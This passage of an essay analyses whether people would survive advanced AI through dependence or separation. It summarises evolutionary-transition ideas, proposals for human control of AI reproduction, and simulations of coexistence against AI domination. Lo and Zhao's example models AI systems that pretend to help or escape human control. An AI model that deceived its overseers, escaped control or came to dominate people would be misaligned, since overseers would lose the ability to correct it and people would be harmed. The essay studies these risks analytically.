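The "parable of the bees" offers a more hopeful picture of dependence. In it, bees in 10,000 BC worry that *Homo sapiens* will one day wipe them out. They are right that people will become powerful, but they overlook pollination, which gives people a reason to look after bees. Machines might similarly find people useful, or keep them in case they become useful later. This might amount to domestication, but according to the parable, domestication hasn't been a catastrophe for pet cats.

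The record for real bees is mixed. Beekeepers look after roughly 100 million hives of honeybees, but the rusty patched bumblebee, once common in eastern North America, has vanished from most of its former range, partly because of pesticides and lost habitat. It pollinates crops too, but its usefulness hasn't protected it because farmers can rent honeybees instead, which is Mohseni's point about competing suppliers. Machines that kept people in case they became useful would also need far fewer than 8 billion of them. A few thousand might be enough, or perhaps the machines would need only good records.

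### Growing together

Dependence would be more secure if neither side could leave. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether people and AI could become so interdependent that natural selection acts on the combination. Their main comparison, explained in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, is with the origin of complex cells. Two independent microbes joined, and one became the mitochondria that now supply the other's descendants with energy. People might likewise become parts of a larger whole that AI coordinates. In many such transitions, the partners lost some autonomy but formed more stable kinds of life, according to a release on idw, a German science news service.

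For natural selection to act on people and their AI as a unit, AI would have to pass from parents to children along with genes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks this would be easy because parents could copy the algorithms on their own devices to their children's. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) adds that the combinations of people and AI would also have to vary and reproduce as units.

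Passing AI systems down within families would do a lot to align their interests with people's. An AI that could reproduce only through one family's children would die out if the family did, so selection would favour versions that helped the children survive. Today's AI spreads less like mitochondria, which children inherit from their mothers, than like flu, which passes between unrelated people. A company trains one model and rents it to millions of unrelated customers, and the model can become more common whether or not a given customer has children.

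Even mitochondria, which can't leave the host cell because most of their genes moved to its nucleus long ago, can sometimes be dispensed with. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors lost their mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do its essential work. If people merged with AI on similar terms, they would give up the ability to live separately without any guarantee that the AI would keep needing them.

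Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned that AI may soon be able to evolve, see the possible transition as a threat. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry fears a transition in which AI replaces people or at least dominates them. The three researchers want to prevent this by keeping the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. AI would then still depend on people in the most basic way, since no system could multiply without their permission.

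Such control would be hard to achieve through punishment alone. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people restrict the copying of systems they judge to be unhelpful, but they judge wrongly 10% of the time. Helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. If the penalty is lighter, systems that ignore people grow faster. If it is heavier, pretenders grow faster, because people sometimes penalize helpful systems by mistake but never penalize successful pretenders. The range would widen if pretending or escaping reduced growth more, so better inspections and secure hardware may matter more than harsher penalties.

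Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also finds that control can be too weak or too strong. The model tracks the wellbeing of people, the development of AI, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict. People and AI each supply something the other needs. The model always settles into a single steady state if the damping forces, including governance, are stronger than the mutual benefits that amplify it. In simulations from 1,225 starting points, 52.5% ended in coexistence and 40.5% in domination by AI. In the remaining 7%, people and AI remained in a relationship that benefited both sides little. The starting level of AI development had the largest effect on the outcome, and a high level generally led to domination.

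The model's index of coexistence is 0.99 with its standard level of governance, 0.32 with no governance, and 0.35 with too much. Excessive governance scores low because the index counts AI's development as part of success, so anything that holds AI back lowers the score. Excessive governance produced no domination in the model, so someone who cared only about human survival might prefer it.

Chakraborty's model also assumes, most importantly for this question, that AI will keep needing what people supply. Its equations include no way for AI to learn to make these things itself, so they can't show whether coexistence would last once AI no longer needed people.

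### Separation against dependence

Separation and dependence are both reasons to hope that people would survive, but they work against each other. Machines that lived entirely apart from people would have to mine their own metals, make their own chips and repair their own faults, and these abilities would end their need for people. In Mohseni's terms, the abilities raise θ towards 1, and in Lo and Zhao's they raise h_A. People would also lose the leverage of strikes and sabotage, because they couldn't reach factories among the asteroids.

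Someone who expects separation can accept all this. Machines that need nothing from people have no reason to support them, but no reason to control them either. Mohseni agrees that if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, people would be no worse off than before it existed. In the competition equations, α is negative when machines help people and zero when they leave and take nothing.

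But machines could stop helping people while still on Earth, and α would then go straight from negative to positive. This seems more likely than machines leaving first. Machines that could run a chip factory on an asteroid could almost certainly run one on Earth, where the air, water, roads and suppliers are already in place, but being able to run one on Earth wouldn't be enough to run one on an asteroid. So there would probably be a period when machines no longer needed people but still used the Earth's land and energy. During that period, only the machines' goals, or laws that someone could still enforce, could protect people.

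The two protections can overlap for a while. The data centres that companies want to put in orbit would take no farmland, but they would still need rockets, chips and newly trained models from Earth. As long as people did most of the work of supplying these, machines in orbit would have a reason to keep people alive and would compete with them relatively little. This is probably the most comfortable arrangement available, but it would last only until robots took over the work on the ground, and companies already have good commercial reasons to build such robots.

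Mohseni suggests measuring how much of AI's labour, chips and power still depends on people, as well as how capable it is. He also argues that people should secure commitments from AI while they can still halt its development, because an AI that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. An agreement to leave the Earth's farmland alone would be easier to get while machines still needed human chip-makers. Once the chip-makers had gone, the agreement would probably have to be enforced by another machine, or by a restraint built into the machines themselves.
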